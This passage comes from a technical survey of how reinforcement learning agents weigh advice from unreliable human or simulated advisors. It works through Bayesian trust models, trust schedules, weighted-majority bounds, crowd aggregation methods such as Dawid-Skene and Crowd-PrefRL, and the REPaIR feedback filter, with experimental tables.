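| No advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows every recommendation | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Five types, fixed | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Five types, may switch | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.3 | 27.8 |

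Agents that learned the advisor's type did about as well as agents given the true value. The RockSample columns also support the earlier argument for guessing low, because agents that assumed 5 when the true value was 1 lost 8.6 points, while those that assumed 1 when it was 5 lost 1.0.

These results are a best case for learning speed. The agent computed Q-values before the first trial and uses them to predict what a good advisor would say, so it is closer to the top row of the table of labels than to the bottom. A reinforcement learning agent starts without these values. The simulated advisors also erred in exactly the way the agent's model assumes.

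Asmar and Kochenderfer relaxed that last condition in one test on Tag by replacing the advisor with a simple sensor. The sensor gave a direction only when the target was within two squares of certain walls and the agent was outside that region. The agents with five types earned about −7.4, compared with the −10.8 they would have earned alone. Because the directions were correct, the test shows that the agents can tolerate incomplete advice but not whether they can tolerate wrong advice.

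### When the advisor changes

An advisor's quality can decline, because people get tired and sensors wear out. An agent that assumes constant quality then needs enough new evidence to outweigh the advisor's whole earlier record. In the two-way comparison above, 100 checked labels from an advisor with C = 0.8 give odds of about 230 million to 1 that the advisor is good. If the advisor then starts guessing, the agent needs about 86 more labels to return to even odds. An advisor could exploit this delay by building up a good record on purpose. This problem is covered in a later section.

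Asmar and Kochenderfer address this by letting the advisor's type change at each step with a small probability, 0.05 in their experiments, with the other four types equally likely to replace it. Each type then always keeps some probability, which limits how much an advisor's past record can outweigh new labels. In the two-way comparison, a 5% chance of switching before each label caps the odds at 19 to 1, and an agent at the cap would return to even odds within about 13 labels on average.

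An experiment on Tag used an advisor whose λ changed at set times. When the advice got worse, the agent that allowed for changes in the advisor's type soon recovered to nearly the best performance possible with such poor advice. The agent that assumed a fixed type took much longer.

The drawback is that without new recommendations, the agent's belief about the advisor drifts back towards equal probabilities for all five types. It loses half of what it has learned after about 11 steps, and little remains after 33, about the length of one trial of Tag. The table shows that this hardly matters when the agent receives a recommendation at every step. When Asmar and Kochenderfer allowed only one request per trial, the agent's average estimate of λ stayed near 3.6, the mean of the five types, whatever the true value was. After the advice declined, this agent still did better than the one with the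 fixed assumption, whose estimate was more accurate at first but slow to follow the change.

The switching probability therefore limits how small a difference in accuracy the agent can detect. An agent that forgets within a few dozen steps can notice when an advisor starts advising at random, if the agent's checks are good, but it can never gather the 600 labels needed to tell a guesser from an advisor who is right 55% of the time. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest tying changes in the advisor to identifiable events, such as a new operator taking over. The agent could then keep what it has learned until such an event occurs, and become more cautious only afterward.

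### Paying to find out

In other experiments, the agent received a recommendation only when it used a move to ask for one. In Tag, the target keeps moving while the agent waits for the answer. Asmar and Kochenderfer ran 10,000 simulations of 15 trials each, with no limit on requests.

| Agent | Requests per trial, random advisor | Reward, random advisor | Requests per trial, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 1 | Requests per trial, λ = 5 | Reward, λ = 5 |
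|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | 2.25 | −11.95 | 1.70 | −10.77 | 1.27 | −9.16 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | 21.57 | −15.01 | 9.17 | −11.74 | 3.53 | −7.34 |
| Five types, fixed | 0.33 | −11.28 | 5.29 | −11.01 | 3.22 | −7.36 |
| Five types, may switch | 5.75 | −12.64 | 6.37 | −11.09 | 3.04 | −7.41 |

Agents that assumed good advice (λ of 2 or 5) asked a random advisor more than 20 times per trial. They could not attribute contradictory answers to a bad advisor, so they presumably kept revising their beliefs about the target and asking again. The agent with five fixed types asked about five times in a whole simulation (0.33 times per trial) and then stopped permanently. The agent that allowed for switching could never rule out that the advisor had improved, so it kept asking and scored nearly two points less per trial than an agent that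 never asked.

The poor advisor with λ = 1 was harder to dismiss than the random one. The agent with five fixed types asked it more than five times per trial and ended up slightly worse off than if it had never asked. This fits the calculation above, in which an advisor who is a little better than chance takes far longer to assess than one who is clearly good or clearly useless.

In RockSample, on an eight-by-eight grid with four rocks, the agents with five types failed in the opposite way. Each request deducted 1 point, and they never asked for advice, even when the advisor was excellent. Given their starting beliefs, one answer was not worth losing a point, but without asking they could not discover that the advisor was good. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked about 2.7 times per trial and earned 11.5 points when that assumption was correct, compared with 10.2 for an agent without advice.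 Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the refusal to ask as rational, which it is given those beliefs, but it means that the prior determines whether the agent ever learns how good the advisor is.

### Trust that follows a timetable

A designer can avoid judging the advisor by reducing trust on a schedule. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), the agent has a model of a trainer's feedback, and the weight on this model shrinks by 2% after every episode. Knox and Stone regard human feedback as rich but flawed and the task's reward as sparse but flawless by definition. The human influence therefore has to fade for the best policy under the reward to remain the best.

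When the influence is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, it halves every 34 episodes and falls to 5% after about 148. Under control sharing, the agent follows the model with probability 1 in the first episode, 0.98 in the second and so on. These probabilities add up to 50, so the model makes about 50 episodes' worth of decisions in total. This caps the trainer's direct influence without any check on the advice, so the cap is the same for a bad trainer as for a perfect one.

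Knox and Stone (2012) replaced the fixed schedule with one that responds to the trainer's activity. The trainer's influence grows in parts of the task where they have recently given feedback and fades elsewhere, so a trainer can step in halfway through learning. As with the table B described earlier, a mistaken trainer who keeps giving feedback keeps their influence.

Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, tested with real people a robot whose "self-confidence" follows a schedule. It starts at zero and, after the seventh episode, rises by 0.2 per episode until it reaches 1. The robot follows its own Q-values with that probability and otherwise follows its model of the person's advice. With the same probability, it also questions a recommendation that contradicts its Q-values. The researchers chose the numbers by hand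 to match how long the robot needed to learn the task, and they acknowledge that the value does not represent the robot's real confidence in its policy.

In the sorting task, 20 people helped the robot put objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. The objects also had two colours, which were irrelevant but easy to mistake for the sorting rule. People could therefore give sound advice about the steps (go to the object, then pick it up) but mostly had to guess the box. The robot reached the maximum reward after a median of 12 episodes with recommendations and 11 with feedback, compared with 16.5 without a person. No group worked with a robot that lacked self-confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the self-confidence schedule and how much from the sound advice about the steps.

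Participants had the final say when the robot questioned them, and only 8 of the 20 accepted all its suggestions. Six refused more than 60% of the suggestions. If a person can overrule the agent, the agent may correctly discount the advice and still have to follow it. One participant wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me," and several wanted the robot to explain its suggestions.

Scherf and colleagues tested the same kind of schedule in a small grid world with a simulated advisor who was wrong in only one state. If the agent's self-confidence rose too early, the agent ignored good advice in the other states, and if it rose too late, the agent followed the bad advice for longer. When the advisor always made the same mistake in that state, the agent with the schedule learned significantly more slowly than an agent with no advisor. Choosing a good schedule requires knowing roughly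 how good the advice is and how fast the agent learns, although the schedule was meant to make much of this knowledge unnecessary.

### Trust that depends on the agent's own progress

Other rules tie trust to signs of the agent's own competence. In the Minecraft experiments by Lin and colleagues, the agent uses its network's loss, which measures how far its predictions of reward miss their targets. It considers advice with probability

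1 / (1 − ½ ln(loss / highest loss so far))

This value is 1 when the loss is at its highest, 0.46 when the loss has fallen to a tenth of that, and 0.30 when it has fallen to a hundredth. The agent therefore relies less on advice as its predictions improve, without a preset schedule. But a low loss only means that the network's predictions are close to its own targets. An agent stuck in one corner of a maze can predict its poor rewards accurately and stop using advice while it still needs help.

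The second part of the method is the agreement rule described in the previous section, and its constants make trust fall slowly and recover easily. If trust is capped at 1, as the design seems to intend, an advisor who always disagreed with the agent would need about 230 disagreements to lose half of it. Below one half, trust recovers whenever the agent and advisor agree more than about 17% of the time. A random advisor choosing among four actions agrees about 25% of the time, so trust would settle near one half instead of falling to zero.

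When the simulated advisor was right half the time, the full method did about as well as learning without advice. Lin and colleagues found it unclear whether the agreement rule helped, and the rule seemed to cancel the benefit of advice as the advisor's accuracy fell. Most of the protection against bad advice may therefore have come from the agent relying more on its own network over time.

In *TIRL*, Rutard, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) give an agent separate models of its human teacher and of how far to trust that teacher. They report that the trust model helped in a maze with several simulated teachers. Like Lin and colleagues, they tested their method with programmed errors.

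### A guarantee without a theory of errors

The weighted-majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in the 1990s, assumes nothing about how the advisor errs, unlike every calculation so far. It starts each source of advice with a weight of 1, chooses the option with the most total weight behind it, and halves the weight of every source that turns out to be wrong.

Suppose there are n sources and the best of them makes m mistakes. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong option, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M errors it is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best source alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be less than that. Solving for M gives

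M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

An agent could use the weighted majority algorithm with two sources, its advisor and its own policy. If its own policy would make 50 mistakes, the combination makes at most 122, even if the advisor is hostile and knows the algorithm. A randomized version picks a source with probability proportional to its weight, and cuts weights by a fraction ε instead of a half. On average, it makes at most (1 + ε)m + (ln n)/ε mistakes, where m is the number the agent's own policy would make and n is the number of sources. With ε = 0.1, that is about 62.

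The guarantee has conditions that reinforcement learning seldom meets. The algorithm needs feedback after every decision on which sources were right, and a beginner lacks that independent check. It counts all mistakes equally, although one step into the ghost loses Pac-Man as many points as 50 pellets earn. It also assumes the sequence of problems is fixed, but an agent's mistake changes which states it reaches next.

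Early errors also count permanently. If the agent's policy makes 40 more mistakes than the advisor while learning, the advisor must then make 40 more than the policy before the two weights are equal again. A minimum weight for each source would shorten that delay, much as the switching probability does for Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent.

### Language models as advisors and as judges

Recent work applies the same choices to language models, where every request costs money and takes time. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* tested two small models as advisors in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in simple English. Before deciding whether to ask, the agent predicts the possible answers and what it would do after each one. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the improvement exceeds the cost of the request.

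An agent that always asked for advice did significantly worse than one that never asked, because the advisor's poor choices kept overriding the agent's improving policy. On a task of going to an object, an agent that asked selectively asked for advice about 80 times, compared with about 3,400 times for the agent that always asked. Its reward was slightly higher, by 0.03, than that of the agent that never asked.

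However, an agent that made the same number of requests early in each episode did just as well. The benefit came from asking rarely, and judging when to ask gave no advantage over this schedule in the experiment. On a second task, where advice did not help, the selective agent still made about 60 requests. A version with a formal guarantee on its estimates was so cautious that it never asked, like the agents in RockSample.

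Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which a partner's work might be wrong. Each scenario involved three decisions, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. The prompts stated the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

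Most of the models responded to the evidence but had more trouble responding in proportion to it. In 36 pairs of histories that differed in the partner's record or behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice correctly, but it picked the best action in both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one case, the best response was to keep a partner on the basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

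The models also bought checks they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price, Gemini bought a check in 26 and Sonnet in 29. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 needless checks would have had no value even if they were free, because no result could have changed the next decision. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial of a partner's work that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities for the partner's reliability in some scenarios, some errors disappeared but new ones appeared.

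## How should an agent weigh several advisors of unequal quality?

An agent with only one advisor can't tell from the labels whether a good advisor is judging a good move or a bad advisor is judging a bad one. Having several advisors judge the same moves removes most of this ambiguity, because how often they agree depends on how accurate each one is.

### Judging advisors by their agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medical records, where different people may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The method infers the true answers and each person's error rates together, using expectation-maximisation, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". In the formulas given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the expectation step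 calculates the probability of each possible answer to each item by multiplying how common that answer is by the probability that each person would have given their answer if it were true. The maximisation step then recalculates how common each answer is and how often each person errs.

A short calculation shows why agreement is enough. Let an advisor's margin be m = 2C − 1, which is 1 for a perfect advisor, 0 for a guesser and negative for one who is usually wrong. If two advisors err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their margins. Suppose advisors X and Y agree on 74% of moves, X and Z on 58%, and Y and Z on 56%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and

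m_X² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64

so X's margin is 0.8 and X's C is 0.9. In the same way, Y's C is 0.8 and Z's is 0.6. With only two advisors there would be one product and two unknowns. Even with three, the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 fit equally well, because reversing every advisor leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. The method therefore still needs an assumption, usually that most advisors are better than chance.

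Dawid and Skene also give each person a separate error rate for each true answer, so their method can handle someone who misses good items more often than they approve bad ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this with twelve simulated annotators, two of them adversarial. When errors differed between the two classes and each item had three labels, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88% of the true labels, while a majority vote and a vote weighted by each annotator's reliability each recovered 79%. In a separate test without the adversarial annotators, the advantage was smaller, at 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

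### What changes when the agent is learning a task

A reinforcement learning agent collects its labels as it plays, so its advisors rarely all judge the same actions. If eight advisors each comment on a fifth of the agent's actions, an action gets 1.6 labels on average, and only about half of all actions get two or more. The agent's rewards help make up for the missing labels. They can also show whether the advisors are mostly right or mostly wrong, which agreement among them cannot show on its own.

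The agent's behaviour also determines which moves the advisors see. An improving agent makes mostly good moves, so an advisor who says "right" to everything starts to look accurate. If 90% of the agent's moves are optimal, 90% of this advisor's labels are correct, and an agent that uses a single accuracy estimate C would multiply the odds that a move is good by 9 for each label. The labels carry no information, because the advisor would have praised a bad move too. Separate error rates for good and bad moves would avoid this mistake, provided the agent still makes enough bad moves to estimate both.

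### Eight advisors at once

Yamagata and colleagues extend Advise by giving each advisor n a separate consistency C_n and a separate label count Δ_n, and multiplying the results:

P(a) ∝ Π_n [ C_n^Δ_n(a) × (1 − C_n)^(sum of Δ_n over the other actions) ]

A "right" from an advisor with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds that a move is good by 9. The multiplier is 4 at C = 0.8, 1.5 at 0.6 and 0.43 at 0.3. Suppose the advisors at 0.8 and 0.6 call a move right and the one at 0.9 calls it wrong. The odds change by a factor of 4 × 1.5 / 9, or 0.67, so the best advisor outweighs the other two. If the advisor at 0.3 also calls the move wrong, the factor rises to 1.6 and the evidence favours the move, because that advisor is usually mistaken.

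In the main experiment on the small Pac-Man board, eight simulated advisors had true consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each commented on a fifth of the agent's actions. The agent's estimates of all eight consistencies converged on the true values, and it clearly outperformed both ordinary Q-learning and an agent that assumed every advisor had a consistency of 0.8.

If the agent assumes the same C for every advisor, the product rule reduces to a majority vote. With these eight advisors, the one at 0.2 then cancels the one at 0.8 on average, as do 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.4 and 0.6. If all eight labelled a move once, and the move had an even chance of being optimal, the majority would be right 62% of the time. Weighting the same labels by the true values of C raises this to 94%. The advisor at 0.9 would supply 41% of the evidence. Those at 0.8 and 0.2 would supply about 20% each, which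 matches the single-advisor tests, in which an advisor at 0.2 helped about as much as one at 0.8.

Yamagata and colleagues combine the advisors' labels to choose a move, but they estimate each advisor's C against the agent's rewards alone. Erskine and colleagues also use the advisors to judge one another, as in Dawid and Skene's method. Suppose a move has an even chance of being optimal based on the rewards, two advisors label it "right", a third labels it "wrong", and the agent currently estimates C at 0.8 for all three. These labels provide no information for the separate estimates. In the joint method, they raise the probability that the move is optimal to 0.8, so each "right" counts as 0.8 of a correct label and the "wrong" as only 0.2. The agent can therefore start judging its advisors before its rewards are informative, but it does so by trusting the majority.

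### Choosing what to ask, and whom

Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which moves to ask about. After each episode, it uses the labels and its Q-values to calculate the probability p that each move it made was optimal, treating the Q-values as more uncertain for moves it has seldom tried. It then asks about the moves with the highest uncertainty. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, peaks at p = 0.5, but an agent with no information gives each of four possible moves a probability of 0.25. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale p so that the measure peaks at p = 0.25. A move then scores 1 bit at p = 0.25, 0.81 at 0.5 and 0.22 at 0.9.

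"Modelling Advisor Accuracy and Consistency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning" tests this in grid worlds with four simulated advisors, whose consistencies were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In Taxi, the agent drives passengers between marked squares. In Frozen Lake, the agent must pass through one or more narrow gates on three of the four maps. The scores are areas under the learning curve, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, and higher scores mean faster learning.

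| Environment | No advice | Random questions | Uncertain moves first | Gain from choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 | 5% |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, easy gates | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 1% |
| Frozen Lake, medium gates | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

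Most of the improvement came from having advice at all. Choosing the questions helped most in the maze, where a few decisions determine whether the agent reaches the goal. Erskine and colleagues suggest that on open maps the agent is often uncertain because several moves are equally good, so asking about them helps little. The open lake is an exception to the pattern, since it gained more than the lake with easy gates. Both advised agents weighed their advisors in the same way, so comparing them doesn't show how much the weighing contributed.

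The same method controlled blood glucose well in a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose among six insulin doses, and five advisors, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, each gave feedback about 10% of the time. For a simulated adult, glucose stayed in the healthy range for 61% of training without advice, 80% with random questions and 89% with questions the method chose. The figures were 46%, 70% and 76% for an adolescent, and 37%, 50% and 54% for a child. These are averages over only five runs per patient, and the advice came from a programmed insulin controller whose answers the simulation altered with errors.

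An agent can also choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) treats choosing a teacher as a separate problem from choosing a question, and assumes that the agent knows each teacher's error rate in advance. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) drops that assumption and adds a price for asking each teacher. When the agent thinks a move is equally likely to be right or wrong, one label gives it 0.53 bits of information from an advisor with C = 0.9 and 0.12 bits from one with C = 0.7, so it is worth paying the better advisor about four and a half times as much per label. An agent that doesn't yet know which advisor is better must also use some questions to find out.

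### Seven experts and a single decision

In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman study a simpler setting, in which the agent's action has no effect on the next state. Their agent, CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts), observes a state, takes one action and receives a reward. The reward therefore measures that action directly, without the delay that makes early Q-values so poor in Pac-Man.

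Each time an expert in CLUE recommends an action, the agent checks whether its own estimates also rank that action highest, and counts the advice as correct or incorrect. Both counts start at 1, and the expert's estimated reliability, ρ, is the correct count divided by the total. When several experts have advised on the same state, the agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each action is best. It takes the most probable action with that probability and otherwise acts on its own. If the probability is below a threshold (0.25 in the experiments), it ignores the advice.

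The published formula gives too little weight to advice from moderately accurate experts. Love and colleagues assume that a mistaken expert picks at random among the wrong actions. With eight actions, a recommendation from an expert who is right half the time (ρ = 0.5) should therefore favour the recommended action over any other by 7 to 1. The formula doesn't divide the probability of error among the seven wrong actions, so it gives the recommended action no advantage.

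Love and colleagues ran CLUE in 100 randomly generated environments, each with 1,024 states, for 80,000 decisions. With a single expert who was always wrong, CLUE did as well as an agent without advice, while an agent that followed every recommendation never learned a good policy. With seven experts, ranging from always wrong to always right, CLUE learned faster than it did with one perfect expert. It ranked all seven correctly by accuracy, but overestimated the least accurate experts and underestimated the most accurate.

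| True reliability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final estimate | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The estimates lie almost exactly on a straight line, as they would if the agent had approved 82% of the correct advice and 11% of the incorrect advice. The errors probably come from early verdicts, because CLUE judged advice before the agent had learned much and never revises its counts.

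### Scoring each proposal instead of each advisor

*AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) scores the actions that advisors propose instead of tracking each advisor's accuracy. At each step, every advisor and the agent's own policy each propose an action. A neural network called the critic, which learns Q-values from the rewards, scores all the proposals and represents its uncertainty about those scores. The agent chooses an action using one random draw from the possible scores, so it occasionally tries a proposal that might be good.

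Each teacher may know only part of the task. In one simulated task, one teacher moves a robot's gripper to a cube and grasps it, and another carries the cube to its target. Switching between teachers at every step could keep the robot from making progress, so the agent changes teachers only if the critic estimates a high enough probability that the change is an improvement.

With both teachers, the agent eventually outperformed a hand-coded teacher for the whole task. With only a noisy version of the grasping teacher, it learned the rest of the task on its own, which none of the comparison methods did. Adding one, two or four teachers that suggested random actions slowed its learning, but it still gained something from the useful ones. The drawback of scoring proposals is that a teacher's good record doesn't count in unfamiliar states, where the critic is least reliable and the agent most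 needs to know which teacher to trust.

### Crowds without a reward signal

When the environment gives little or no reward, agreement among advisors is the main evidence of their accuracy. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combine "right" and "wrong" labels from several advisors into a verdict, which the agent uses as its reward. Trust in an advisor rises after agreement with the verdict and falls after disagreement, and it changes more when the verdict is more certain. The agent stores each verdict and is more likely to ask again about the doubtful ones. In simulations, these verdicts were more accurate than those of majority voting, weighted voting or Bayes' rule alone. The method assumes that more than half the advisors are better than chance.

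*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a similar idea to preferences, where people watch two clips of an agent's behaviour and say which is better. The method puts the agreement between each pair of people in a matrix. If their errors are independent, each entry is roughly the product of the two people's margins, as in the calculation with X, Y and Z. The matrix's leading eigenvector, which summarises its main pattern, then gives the margins up to a common scale factor, and the method uses them as voting weights.

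Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points, and it nearly always beat the crowd's best member. The advantage was larger when members differed more in accuracy. In a crowd where weighting reduced errors by about 4 points, agents also earned more reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. Every member had to answer every question, which real advisors seldom do.

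### When advisors copy one another

All these methods multiply or add the advisors' evidence as if their errors were independent. Suppose three advisors with C = 0.7 praise a move that had an even chance of being right before they gave their advice. If their errors are independent, the odds that the move is right are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, so the agent should be 93% confident. If two of them simply copy the third, the agent has only one opinion and should be 70% confident. If all three give one shared answer a fifth of the time and judge separately otherwise, the agent should be 84% confident.

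Copying does more damage when the agent also infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose X has a C of 0.9 and answers independently, while Y and Z have a C of 0.7 and always give the same answer. X agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The earlier calculation gives Y and Z an accuracy of 100% and X an accuracy of 66%, so the agent would overrule X, its best advisor, whenever Y and Z disagreed with X.

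Rewards can correct the accuracy estimates, but they don't stop the agent from counting copied advice more than once. Even with the correct C of 0.7 for each copier, the agent multiplies the odds that a label is right by 12.7 when three copiers agree on it, which is enough to outweigh a contrary label from an advisor with a C of 0.9. The agent can detect copying only on moves whose right answer is known. Two independent advisors with a C of 0.7 would both be wrong on 9% of those moves, and two copiers on 30%. After detecting the copying, the agent could count the copiers as one advisor.

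Yamagata and colleagues state that their rule requires independent sources. Their simulated advisors were independent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people who learned the game from the same faulty guide.

### When the majority shares a mistake

Advisors can make the same mistake without copying one another. Suppose five of seven advisors remember the arcade rule and praise a step into the ghost, and the other two condemn it. At Ĉ = 0.8, the agent multiplies the odds of the step by 4³, or 64. A single collision would correct this, because at Yamagata and colleagues' settings the 25-point drop in the step's Q-value divides its odds by about 17 million.

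A mistake is much harder to correct when its penalty comes later. A few moves before the collision, the Q-values may differ by only 1 point, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2, too little to outweigh the majority's factor of 64. An agent that lets its advisors judge one another would also lower its estimates for the two advisors who were right.

Searching for the best expert doesn't help if every expert has the same bias. *Dealing with expert bias in collective decision-making*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes an algorithm for single decisions like those in CLUE. It learns to identify and counteract biased advice, so even a poor group can be informative. When agreement is the only evidence, as in Crowd-PrefRL, and the majority shares a mistake, everyone else is judged against that mistake.

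### When advisors want different things

C measures agreement with one optimal policy, so it assumes that every advisor has the same goal. An advisor who wants Pac-Man to stay far from the ghost, even if that means scoring fewer points, would get a low C without making any mistakes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023), the 100 simulated annotators all judge by the same true reward. They are diverse in how randomly they choose, how short-sighted they are, how often they make mistakes and how readily they call two clips equal. The method limits how far the learned reward can vary and gives more weight to the more confident of several reward models. On a simulated walking task, annotator errors cut a standard algorithm's score roughly in half, and the method recovered nearly all of the loss. This is a good result for noisy feedback, but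 the method offers no way to serve people with different goals, which Xue and colleagues describe as a separate line of research.

Real disagreement often contains information that such smoothing would remove. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. A typical pair might split them 62, 25 and 13. Models trained on the full split were better at predicting which new pairs people would disagree about (correlation 0.64) than models trained on the majority's answer (0.49). If the minority's answers had been random mistakes, training on the full split would have helped little.

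Crowd-PrefRL can sometimes find a minority with its own goal. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people judging a hopping robot, 11 of whom wanted it to move forward fast and 4 of whom wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs. A negative weight reverses a vote, so a single pooled reward would count the minority's answers against its own goal. With 150 people, the method could sort them into two groups and recover each group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less.

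Later in training, when the robot had learned both to move forward and to jump, the groups became indistinguishable. In the clips where it moved forward fastest, it also tended to jump highest, so everyone preferred the same clips. To find out whether its advisors share a goal, an agent therefore has to ask about behaviour that serves one goal at the expense of another.

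## What if an advisor is right in some situations and wrong in others?

Most methods for weighing several advisors give each one a single accuracy, which can hide where it makes mistakes. Suppose an advisor is always right in 90% of Pac-Man states and always wrong in the other 10%. If the agent visits all states equally often, the advisor's accuracy C is 0.9, and Advise multiplies a move's odds of being best by 9 each time the advisor labels it "right". In a state where the advisor is always wrong, three "right" labels on the same wrong move multiply its odds by 9³, or 729.

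As with the misinformed advisor described earlier, the second and third labels only repeat the first, but Advise still counts them, so the agent's own rewards have to offset all three. With the one-best formula and Boltzmann exploration at temperature 1.5, the best move's Q-value must be about 10 points higher than the wrong move's to cancel three such labels, and 33 points higher to cancel ten.

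Using the advisor's average accuracy also wastes information in the labels. An agent that knew in which states the advisor was wrong could reverse the labels from those states and get a full bit of information from every label, instead of 0.53 bits.

### Judging a label by how the episode ended

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe this situation with an "imperfect feedback" version of the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task. To the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, they add two feedback functions. F*(s, a) is the feedback a perfect advisor would give and F(s, a) is the feedback the agent receives. A corruption function Γ turns one into the other:

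F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

In Advise, Γ flips each label at random with the same probability everywhere. Here, Γ can depend on the state and the action. The agent needs the inverse of Γ to recover the correct feedback, but it can't measure Γ without already having that feedback.

Their algorithm, REPaIR, therefore uses a rougher check that is available earlier, the total reward of a whole episode. For each labelled action in each state, the agent remembers R_max, the highest total reward of any episode that included that action. It then places this value on a scale from 0 to 1:

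g = (R_max(s, a) − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max)

The agent's trust in a "right" label is g, and its trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − g. The agent keeps a label if trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. A learning algorithm such as Advise then uses the filtered labels.

REPaIR can correct the advisor who mistakes the ghost for a prize. Stepping into the ghost always loses the agent 500 points, so even the best episode with that step ends badly. The g for that step is close to 0, and the agent treats the advisor's "right" as "wrong". To correct the advisor's "wrong" for escaping, the agent has to escape against the advice and go on to win at least once. The g for the escaping move is then close to 1, and the agent treats "wrong" as "right".

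However, g measures whether a good episode can include the action, not whether the action is good. In the simulated task that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, the agent must put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It earns 100 points for ending correctly, loses 10 for ending at the wrong time and loses 1 for every other action, so a perfect episode is worth 94. Suppose the agent puts an object in a bin, takes it out again and then makes no more mistakes, finishing with 92 points. If the recorded totals run from −20 to 94, removing the object has a g of 0.98. If the advisor correctly calls that pointless step "wrong", the feedback has a trust of 0.02, and with the thresholds chosen for policy shaping, REPaIR would turn it into praise.

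The filter also depends on the agent having completed the task at least once. Until then, the best total it can have received is −10, from giving up immediately. Giving up then has a g of 1, so REPaIR inverts the advisor's correct criticism of it. R_max also never falls. This suits a task like this one, where actions always have the same effect, but in Pac-Man a reckless step that once came before a win would keep its high score even if it usually led to a collision.

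### What REPaIR gains and loses

In the simulation, the advisor gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states, from 0% to 100%. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to three algorithms: policy shaping with Advise's per-action formula, and versions of action biasing and control sharing. Each algorithm has a trust parameter, which they fixed at 0.8 when using REPaIR. They then compared each algorithm's total reward over 100 episodes with that of the same algorithm without REPaIR at ten trust settings between 0 and 1. The table shows how many of those ten settings earned significantly less reward than the REPaIR version, and how many earned significantly more.

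| States with correct feedback | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | beat 5, lost to 4 | beat 7, lost to 2 | beat 7, lost to 2 |
| 20% | beat 6, lost to 0 | beat 7, lost to 1 | beat 7, lost to 2 |
| 40% | beat 10, lost to 0 | beat 10, lost to 0 | beat 8, lost to 0 |
| 60% | beat 5, lost to 3 | beat 3, lost to 4 | beat 0, lost to 4 |
| 80% | beat 5, lost to 2 | beat 3, lost to 3 | beat 0, lost to 4 |
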